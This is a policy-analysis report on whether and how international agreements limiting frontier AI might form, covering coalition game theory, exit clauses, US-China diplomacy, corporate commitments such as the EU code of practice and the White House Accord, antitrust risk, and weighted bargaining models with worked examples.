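In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) studied whether players who can sign, merge and cancel agreements will reach one that covers everyone, and whether it will last. He proved that such an agreement, once reached, lasts however patient the players are. With three players, it always forms. With more players, it forms if everyone prefers any full agreement to any partial one. If some would do better in a smaller group, he could neither prove that the full agreement must form nor construct a case in which it never does.

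Patience makes agreement less certain in his model, because a patient state loses little by holding out for a larger share. Faster talks have the same effect, because a state loses less with each round of delay. If the states divide the long-term benefits of an agreement instead of the immediate ones, and every agreement has long-term benefits for its signatories as a group, the full agreement forms after a limited number of steps.

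Heitzig's model produces lasting agreements and Barrett's produces small coalitions, mainly because the models differ in what happens when a member leaves. In Barrett's model, the remaining members keep cooperating, so the one that left can free-ride. In Heitzig's, which he illustrates with carbon markets, cancelling an agreement ends it for everyone. A treaty between the United States and China would be closer to Heitzig's case, and one with a hundred members closer to Barrett's. But Heitzig assumes that players can compensate each other without limit and that the payoffs of each arrangement never change. A new generation of AI models could change what either country gains from a treaty, so his theorem does not justify expecting a frontier AI treaty to be permanent.

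### Exit clauses

States that expect their interests to change want to know how they could leave an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a single state can leave. Several let a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

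A planned ending matters more for an AI treaty, because limits on AI also delay its benefits and may become unnecessary if safety research succeeds. Finke proposes a compute cap agreed by China and the members of NATO. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave earlier with four months' notice.

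Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the treaty suddenly began to catch up, the members could leave in time to stay ahead. The period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Short notice makes joining less risky, but it gives the other members less time to respond when one leaves. Open withdrawal still gives a rival more warning than secret cheating does, so in Aarne and Petrie's model it should give the leaver a smaller advantage.

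The fixed term also changes who holds a veto. During the first five years, a state that wants to relax the cap needs the others' agreement. After that, the treaty ends by default, so a state that wants it to end only has to refuse an extension. Finke also notes that AI developers who expected no renewal could spend the last part of the term preparing to expand.

### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

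The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, largely overcame free-riding. Twenty-four countries negotiated it in 1987, and every UN member later ratified it. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that developed countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals involved, by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

One reason was that the protocol restricted members' trade in these chemicals with non-members. *Earth stewardship* uses the protocol to illustrate how a treaty can change incentives so that every state, instead of being tempted to defect, wants to take part if enough others do.

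In the ten-state example, joining costs a state 10 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 4. Suppose trade restrictions also cost an outsider 1 for each member and cost the members nothing. With five members, a sixth state would get 14 by joining and 15 by staying out, so it stays out. With seven members, an eighth would get 22 by joining and 21 by staying out, so it joins. The last two states then also gain by joining, and all ten end up with 30 each.

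The difficulty is getting the first seven states to join. Requiring eight ratifications before the treaty takes effect can solve this, because it protects the early joiners. Each member then gets 22 as soon as the treaty takes effect. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol required at least eleven ratifications, from countries that together used two-thirds of the world's controlled chemicals.

Trade measures were not the only cause of the Montreal Protocol's success. American officials estimated that for the United States, the most important member, the benefit of cutting CFCs (b) would exceed the cost (c) even if no other country cut them. In 1990 the parties also agreed on a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and China and India joined within two years.

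Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders, or keep outsiders' AI products off their markets. This would put the most pressure on countries that depend on American or Chinese technology. It would do less to bring in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so other states could hardly deny them to the United States, and China is already subject to American export controls.

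Offering China better access to chips may not achieve much either. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can get under approved export licences, because China is developing its own. Trade measures could therefore add countries to a treaty that already included the US and China, but they probably couldn't create such a treaty.

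### What Washington and Beijing say

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) also quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. This suggests he thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely and places a high value on winning, and both views would make his government reluctant to accept limits. The United States also has the stronger position in a race, with models that Finke estimates are about seven months ahead of China's.

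His government preferred voluntary guidelines in the weapons talks, and its White House Accord with AI companies is also voluntary.

The White House is willing to talk to China, though. The White House and China's State Council published almost identical accounts of September's agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Neither account mentions a treaty, inspections or limits on models.

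Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. These aims are shallow in the sense used by Downs and his co-authors, but they also put little burden on either government, and a government gains from an incident warning even while it races the other.

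President Xi is publicly more supportive of coordination. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. But the WAICO agreement, which China proposed, does not limit Chinese models, and China abstained in October's UN vote on autonomous weapons. Its support for institutions and general principles is therefore weak evidence that it would accept inspections.

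Bessent also announced on CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how this would work or who would monitor it. The Global Times account mentions human control of AI but no agreement on military decisions. Xi and President Biden made a narrower statement in November 2024, also non-binding, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

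The two countries are still competing over chips. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes the consultant George Chen, who thought both sides might prefer to start with farm trade because it is easier than AI. According to the September accounts, the two governments would hold another exchange on AI in November, but by early December neither appeared to have reported a separate session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

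Britain takes over the G20 presidency at that summit, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to agree on an AI safety "pact" in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, says he would need American and Chinese approval and few people know what form the pact would take. British officials plan to begin with private talks.

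### What a serious incident could change

Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that these incentives rule out a preventive treaty. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it needs little from other countries. Verification would expose secrets that both powers guard closely, and other countries have too little leverage to push them into a treaty. Leicht also thinks governments would keep changing their minds about AI during the years a treaty takes to negotiate, as happened with the EU's AI Act, which almost failed when AI became a prominent political issue.

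Chatham House reaches much the same conclusion and adds that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Its chapter cites Leicht and its reasoning is close to his, so a forecaster should not count the two as independent opinions.

Leicht wrote that most governments hardly understood the importance of AI, but by late 2026 presidents were discussing it at summits. His argument about incentives has held up better, since those summits have produced talks but no limits. The weakest part of his case may be the claim that the United States needs nothing from others, because American law can restrain American companies but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from causing a catastrophe that also harms Americans.

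Leicht and Chatham House expect rules to come in response to a crisis, when doing nothing becomes worse for states than cooperating. Leicht's examples include the naval treaty of 1922, which Britain and the United States signed once Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the Americans had less need for more ships. He expects leaders to negotiate narrow agreements in a hurry and recommends that researchers have short, simple proposals ready for them.

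Aarne and Petrie's inequality suggests that the kind of incident would affect whether an agreement could hold. Suppose winning is worth 2, a cheater has a 60% chance of winning and the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Multiplying 2 by 0.6 and by the 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.08, which is above 1, so an agreement would not hold. If an accident persuaded both governments that the probability of catastrophe was 20%, the product would fall to 0.96 and an agreement could hold. But the same accident might convince them that AI is more powerful than they had thought. If they then valued winning at 2.5, the product would rise to 1.2 and an agreement would again not hold.

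A laboratory losing control of its own model would mainly increase the fear of catastrophe, while a devastating cyberattack by one power on its rival might mainly increase the desire to win. A forecaster who expects a crisis to produce a treaty should therefore estimate the chance of each kind of crisis separately.

A crisis may also produce a binding treaty that requires little of its members. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, states took only five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which entered into force that October. It obliges governments to warn other countries when radioactive material may cross a border. States did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it relies on governments to review one another's reports rather than on inspections.

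## How companies take part in making rules

Governments make treaties, but a treaty on frontier AI would mostly regulate work done inside about a dozen companies. They build the models, employ many of the people who understand them best, and would have to carry out the rules. Yet companies almost never get a vote on international rules. The main exception is the International Labour Organization, where each country sends four delegates, two from the government, one representing employers and one representing workers, and all four vote on new conventions. No body that discusses frontier AI has copied this arrangement.

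Companies influence the rules as lobbyists, advisers, co-signatories and standard-writers. A company can play all four roles at once, but each should change a forecast in a different way.

### Four roles

A company lobbies to change what a government wants from the talks, which the spatial model represents as a shift in the government's ideal point. A forecaster who also adds the company as a veto player counts the company's opposition twice.

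Companies sometimes lobby for international rules. In September 1986, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the American CFC industry's lobby group backed international limits because it expected regulation at home and wanted foreign competitors to face it too. Some AI executives now make similar appeals. At the G7 summit in Évian, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an "international forum" where countries could draw up limits on AI, and said that governments should not leave safety to technology companies, according to Newsday. Such appeals commit a company to little, so its comments on an actual draft are better evidence of what it would accept.

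Companies advise negotiators on what they can measure, which tests work and what a safeguard would cost. One aim of the AI summits from the start was to give companies a place to present and improve their own safety frameworks, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* Companies' advice probably affects how precise a rule is more than whether states adopt one, since officials who cannot check a technical claim have reason to keep the duty vague or to copy what companies already do. The EU has tried to depend less on companies for this advice. Its AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

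Companies sometimes sign a text alongside governments. This is quick because nobody has to ratify anything. But companies cannot be parties to an ordinary treaty, so a text signed by both is almost certainly soft law. News that more companies have joined a declaration should therefore barely change the probability that the declaration itself will bind anyone.

Companies also help write international standards. At ISO and the IEC, two of the main standards bodies, national committees vote on the standards, but company engineers do much of the drafting because their employers can pay for their time. A forecaster may see no effect until years later, when a law refers to the standard and so adopts the engineers' definitions.

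### How a voluntary text becomes binding

A law can state a duty in general terms and refer to a standard for the details. EU product law has worked this way for decades. Under international trade law, members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. An international benchmark for AI models could thus gain some legal weight in more than 160 countries without an AI treaty.

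Governments can also make compliance a condition of selling in their market. This applies to foreign developers too, but only if they consider the market worth the effort of complying. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty.

Contracts are a third route. Card companies wrote the security standard for payment cards, and shops must follow it because their contracts with banks require it. Cloud providers or government buyers could use contracts in the same way to require AI developers to follow a safety code. However, a contract binds only its parties and creates no duty for any state. In the United States, regulators can also treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, so even a pledge has some legal force.

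The threat of regulation works differently, because it explains why companies write voluntary texts at all. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) modelled companies that regulate themselves to head off a law. In a simplified version, a voluntary measure is worth its cost, v, to a company if

v < (p₀ − p₁) × r

where r is what a law would cost the company, p₀ is the probability of a law without the measure, and p₁ is the probability with it. Suppose a law would cost 100. If the measure lowers its probability from 40% to 10%, the company would spend up to 30 on it. If the probability was only 5% to begin with, the company would never spend more than 5. Voluntary commitments should therefore be strongest where a law looks likely, and companies have less reason to keep them once the threat has passed.

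### The EU's code of practice

Companies influenced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI through several of these routes, but they did not draft it. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts, among them Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting over about ten months and took comments from around a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaigners. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access.

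The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for models above its compute threshold. According to the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, providers of those models have to keep a safety framework up to date, identify systemic risks and work out how they might unfold.

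OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. Google did too, while warning that the rules might slow approvals or expose trade secrets, as Mint's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* reported. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. (A separate EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It says nothing about support for the safety rules.)

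Meta did not sign the code, but the AI Act's duties still apply to it, as they do to every provider. The code is one way to meet those duties. The Act lets providers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but reserves the formal presumption of compliance for official European standards, which are meant to come later. UGGC Avocats goes slightly further than the Act, writing that signatories should enjoy a presumption of compliance. Companies that do not sign have to prove compliance by other means, and the Commission has said it will check them more strictly. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU.

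The Act also included a threat of regulation, since the Commission could have written common rules itself if the code had not been ready by August 2025. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore had little to gain from stopping the process.

### What enforcement has added

For a year the AI Office could only encourage providers to comply. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

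The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and reportedly went to companies that included some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

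The lawyer Mätzler concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. His firm represents providers in these dealings, so he has seen the requests first-hand. If he is right, the AI Office uses the code to judge even companies that rejected it.

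On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A recall is a much more severe step than a request for information, and recalling a leading American model would probably cause a dispute with Washington. How the Commission would act in such a case is still uncertain.

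Lawmakers passed the AI Act in 2024, before anyone drafted the code, so the thirteen months between the code's publication and its enforcement don't show that soft law on AI hardens quickly. The case is good evidence that a voluntary text can supply the details of an existing law, but much weaker evidence that a voluntary text leads to a law where none exists, as would have to happen at the international level.

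### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the one-page text morally binding.

Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that this monitoring works, and a board committee will receive reports from both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no government auditor and no common testing method. The companies that signed the Accord will meet regularly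 to set standards themselves.

The original text had no dates, but officials met the companies on 3 December and announced some, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January.

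Forecasters will soon be able to check these promises. Most or all of the six will probably name an auditor on time, since that is easy and a failure would be obvious. It is much less certain that the auditors will see enough to find a serious problem, or that the public will learn what they find. The Accord, which Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, sets no penalty, does not require companies to publish the audits and does not limit what they may train.

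### The Paris Call

President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* names the three added countries as participants in the meeting but not as signatories, so the Dutch government may have confused the two groups. The call remains open to new supporters.

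Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to keep mechanisms for shutting models down even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets each company decide when outsiders may test its models. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In France this promise refers to the AI Act, but it adds little in the United States, where the federal testing scheme is voluntary.

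The call sets no deadlines, shared risk limits or penalties. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Bessent joined the discussion. The list of participants included nobody representing the EU, whose law is the strictest that any signatory has to follow. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that nobody has explained how the commitments will be enforced.

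Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX made promises to the American government but made no similar ones in Paris. They may have been following the government's lead, or they may have preferred a text that let them set the standards.

### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

The signatories of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) named the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit among the earlier agreements that laid the groundwork for their own. Sixteen companies made those commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with the risks it would consider intolerable by the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below an intolerable level.

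| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | July 2025 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Company signatories | 16, later 20 | About two dozen at first | 6 | 10 |
| Outside testing | Where companies think it appropriate | Expected for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Auditor that the company hires | Where "appropriate and proportionate" |
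| Deadline | Framework by February 2025 | AI Act enforceable since August 2026 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | None | None |

Publishing a framework was the easiest thing to check. By March 2025, within a month or so of the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies had done so, according to a count by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. These included most of the leading American developers, though xAI had published only a draft, which it did not replace until August.

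The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to assess, because each company sets its own threshold and can change it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that it would achieve little by stopping while competitors carried on. Companies and critics also disagree about what counts as a breach. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by failing to publish safety information promptly when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments.

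Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on their 2023 voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was about 50%, but only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. Part of that gap may be due to secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security. Still, companies will probably keep promises to publish something more often than promises that would delay a product.

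### The antitrust problem

The obvious answer to Anthropic's argument about competitors is for them to slow down together, but that may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreeing to release better products more slowly seems to do that.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would leave customers with worse products for their money. They trace the coordination to a statement that senior employees of several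 laboratories signed in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American courts have long protected rivals who lobby together for a law. To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the four executives made an agreement, and expressing similar views in public may not amount to one.

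If the companies did make an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the defence of engineers who had agreed not to bid against each other on price and argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei had seen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that companies need not wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

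Trump's signature on the Accord does not waive antitrust law either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld oil companies' convictions for price fixing and said that tacit approval from federal officials would not have protected them. Setting common safety tests is less risky than agreeing on a slower pace, because courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its harm to competition. The companies can therefore probably write the Accord's minimum standards together, but they would take a larger risk if those standards barred everyone from releasing a model before a set date.

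The legal risk makes a private agreement to slow down less likely and gives companies that want one a reason to ask for a law or treaty. Under a treaty, each company would obey its own government rather than make a deal with its rivals, but the government has to be willing to act. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "hoax", and that the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a club that had drafted its rules before announcing its guest list. Amodei had also written in his essay of widening America's lead over China, which made the essay a poor opening offer to Beijing.

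### Preparing the law or replacing it

Company commitments may lead to binding law by showing lawmakers what is feasible. The safety frameworks are the best example in AI. A few developers wrote them voluntarily in 2023, twenty companies had promised them by early 2025, and in September 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. A company that already has a framework loses little from such a law and gains if its competitors must write one too. The Accord allows for the same development, since its signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

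International precedents exist, but they took longer. From 1989 two UN agencies ran a voluntary scheme under which governments could refuse imports of certain hazardous chemicals. States turned it into the Rotterdam Convention in 1998, and the treaty entered into force in 2004. Because UN agencies designed the scheme, it is better evidence about soft law in general than about companies' own promises.

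Commitments may also replace law by making it seem unnecessary. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) tested this in experiments on environmental rules with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less interested in strict regulation when told that companies had taken modest voluntary measures. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Voluntary programmes can reduce interest in regulation without solving the problem. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied a safety programme that American chemical companies set up after the Bhopal disaster, and found that its members cut their pollution more slowly than other companies did.

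Recent diplomacy offers some support for this view. In September and October 2026, France tried to create a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States declined to join the other six members in a joint statement and asked to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative*. An American official called the proposal vague, worried about bureaucracy, and pointed to the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body that works with industry. The administration opposes international regulation in general and might well have refused without this domestic arrangement, but the arrangement gave it a reason to cite.

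The law firm Crowell & Moring also sees the Accord as a turn towards lighter regulation in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and quotes Trump calling it "self-policing". Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Canada, as saying of the Paris Call that voluntary standards without regulators "will never work". The Seoul record is more mixed than his opinion suggests.

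Whether a voluntary commitment leads to law or replaces it probably depends on which companies have not joined. Companies that face a burden their rivals avoid have a reason to want the commitment made compulsory, but if the whole industry has joined, it can tell lawmakers that the problem is already being handled. The Accord covers most of the leading American developers, so it is more likely to delay a federal law than to lead to one. The Paris Call does not include Google or Meta, so its signatories have more reason to want common rules, but none of the six governments that signed can impose those rules on an American company's work in the United States. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due around the beginning of February 2027, just after the deadline for minimum standards. A recommendation to turn those standards into law would justify a higher estimate of the chance of binding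 American rules, and a smaller increase for a treaty.

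## Models that predict outcomes from positions, influence and salience

Vetoes, drafts, incentives and lobbying affect what states agree to, so a forecaster has to combine them into a prediction. Since the 1980s, political scientists have built models that do this from a few numbers about each party. Most of these models predict a point on a scale, such as how strict a rule will be, rather than the probability that talks succeed. Researchers have tried them mainly on EU laws, and a few times on global climate talks.

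### The numbers that go in

The forecaster first divides the negotiation into the issues on which the parties disagree. Each issue becomes a scale from 0 to 100, often running from the least to the most ambitious outcome. The forecaster then gives each party a position, a salience and an influence score for every issue.

In *Predicting Paris*, Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2016) did this for the 2015 climate talks. They identified 13 issues, including who should pay for climate finance and what legal form the duty to cut emissions should take. They chose 16 parties, both single countries and blocs, but left out the G77 because its members already appeared elsewhere and did not always agree. They took positions from 185 documents and from interviews with negotiators. They estimated salience from how often and how strongly a party had raised an issue. A team of negotiators and some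 of the authors scored influence separately, and their scores were similar. Some parties had no clear position on an issue, as with Brazil and China on emission goals for 2050 and 2100.

These scales treat equal distances as equal political differences, so a move from 20 to 40 should be as large a concession as one from 60 to 80, but nobody can verify that. The numbers are also rough. In a widely used set of 162 issues from EU lawmaking, three-quarters of the recorded outcomes are multiples of ten. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita takes this as a sign of crude coding.

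Of those 162 issues, 33 had only two possible answers. Whether a rule on frontier AI will be binding seems to be the same kind of issue, so a forecast of 43 would match no possible outcome. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by adding real intermediate outcomes to the scale, such as a treaty that makes reporting duties binding but leaves safety standards voluntary.

Influence is probably the hardest input to estimate. Researchers who study the EU often calculate it from the voting rules with the Shapley–Shubik index. They take every possible order in which the parties could join a coalition and count how often each party's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Under unanimity, the last party to join is always decisive, so every party gets the same score. For a UN forum that works by consensus, the index would give Andorra the same score as the United States, so forecasters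 of global talks have to rely on expert judgement instead.

### The compromise model

The simplest model predicts that the outcome will be the average of the parties' positions, weighted by influence times salience. Jan van den Bos proposed it in 1991 for decisions in the European Community. If c is a party's influence, s its salience and x its position, the forecast is

(c₁s₁x₁ + c₂s₂x₂ + …) ÷ (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + …)

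Suppose five parties are negotiating how strict a rule on frontier AI should be. Each openly asks for the level of strictness it most wants, and experts give the parties these scores.

| Party | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) | Weight × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| B | 35 | 90 | 60 | 5,400 | 189,000 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 |
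| D | 60 | 30 | 80 | 2,400 | 144,000 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 90 | 5,400 | 378,000 |
| Total | | | | 20,800 | 895,000 |

The forecast is 895,000 ÷ 20,800, or about 43. E has as much weight as B despite having less influence, because it cares more. If experts had given all five parties equal influence, the forecast would be 48.

The model uses stated positions as inputs, so a party can shift the forecast by exaggerating. If A asked for 0 instead of 20, the forecast would fall to 37. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate what a government wants, which may differ from its opening statement.

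Using an average to describe bargaining has a basis in game theory. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash argued that reasonable bargainers would choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains compared with no agreement. The product is very small if one party gains almost nothing, so the Nash bargaining solution protects every party to some extent. In *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, Schneider, Finke and Bailer set out a later version that raises each party's gain to the power of its influence.

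The political scientist Christopher Achen showed that the weighted average approximates this solution under certain conditions. Suppose a party's loss from an outcome y is s(y − x)², so that large deviations from its position hurt disproportionately, and that every party would lose a much larger amount, K, if the talks failed. Its gain from agreement is then K − s(y − x)². Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms:

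c₁ ln[K − s₁(y − x₁)²] + c₂ ln[K − s₂(y − x₂)²] + …

When K is very large, ln(K − z) is close to ln K − z/K. The best outcome is then approximately the one that minimises

c₁s₁(y − x₁)² + c₂s₂(y − x₂)² + …

The value of y that does this is the weighted average.

The approximation depends on K. In the five-party example, if failure simply leaves the status quo of 10 in place, the exact Nash solution is about 24. If failure also gives every party a loss as large as a party with full salience would suffer from the worst outcome on the scale, the solution rises to 41. It approaches 43 as that loss grows.

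This explains an apparent contradiction with the veto model, in which A accepts nothing above 30 under unanimity. The compromise model's forecast of 43 would leave A worse off than the status quo, which the exact Nash solution never does to any party. But suppose a failed negotiation would hurt A as much as an outcome 15 points further from its ideal, perhaps because its allies would blame it. A already tolerates a distance of 10, so it would now tolerate 25 and accept anything up to 45, including 43. If failure would hurt A by less than about 13 points, A would veto the rule that the compromise model predicts.

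Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén argue in *Evidence with insight* that EU members make concessions to whoever cares most about an issue because they expect the same treatment when their own interests are at stake. The United States and China have much less reason to expect that from each other. The compromise model is therefore more useful for estimating what a frontier AI agreement would contain than for judging whether there will be one.

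### The Exchange Model

The compromise model forecasts each issue separately, so it leaves out trades between issues. Frans Stokman and Reinier van Oosten added these trades in their 1994 Exchange Model. They used the compromise forecast as each party's estimate of the outcome without trades, then looked for pairs of parties that could both gain by trading.

Two parties can trade if they are on opposite sides of the forecast on two issues and differ in the relative importance they give those issues. The model measures a party's dissatisfaction on each issue as salience times the distance between the party's position and the forecast. Suppose the five parties are also negotiating the size of a fund to help poorer countries use AI. With the positions and saliences below, and the same influence scores as before, the compromise forecast for the fund is 50.

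| Party | Position on the fund | Salience of the fund | Position on strictness | Salience of strictness | Gain or loss from a trade between A and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 20 | 60 | +252 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 35 | 60 | −528 |
| C | 10 | 45 | 40 | 40 | −462 |
| D | 10 | 60 | 60 | 80 | +24 |
| E | 20 | 30 | 70 | 90 | +252 |

A cares more about the fund and E cares more about strictness, so E supports a larger fund and A supports a stricter rule. One party moves all the way to the other's position, and the other moves just far enough to make their gains equal. E moves on the fund from 20 to A's position of 80, and because E has a tenth of the total weight on that issue, the forecast rises by 6 points. A moves on strictness from 20 to about 37, which raises that forecast by the 4.8 points needed for equal gains, to about 48. A gains 90 × 6 on the fund and loses 60 × 4.8 on strictness,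 while E gains 90 × 4.8 on strictness and loses 30 × 6 on the fund, so each ends up 252 better off.

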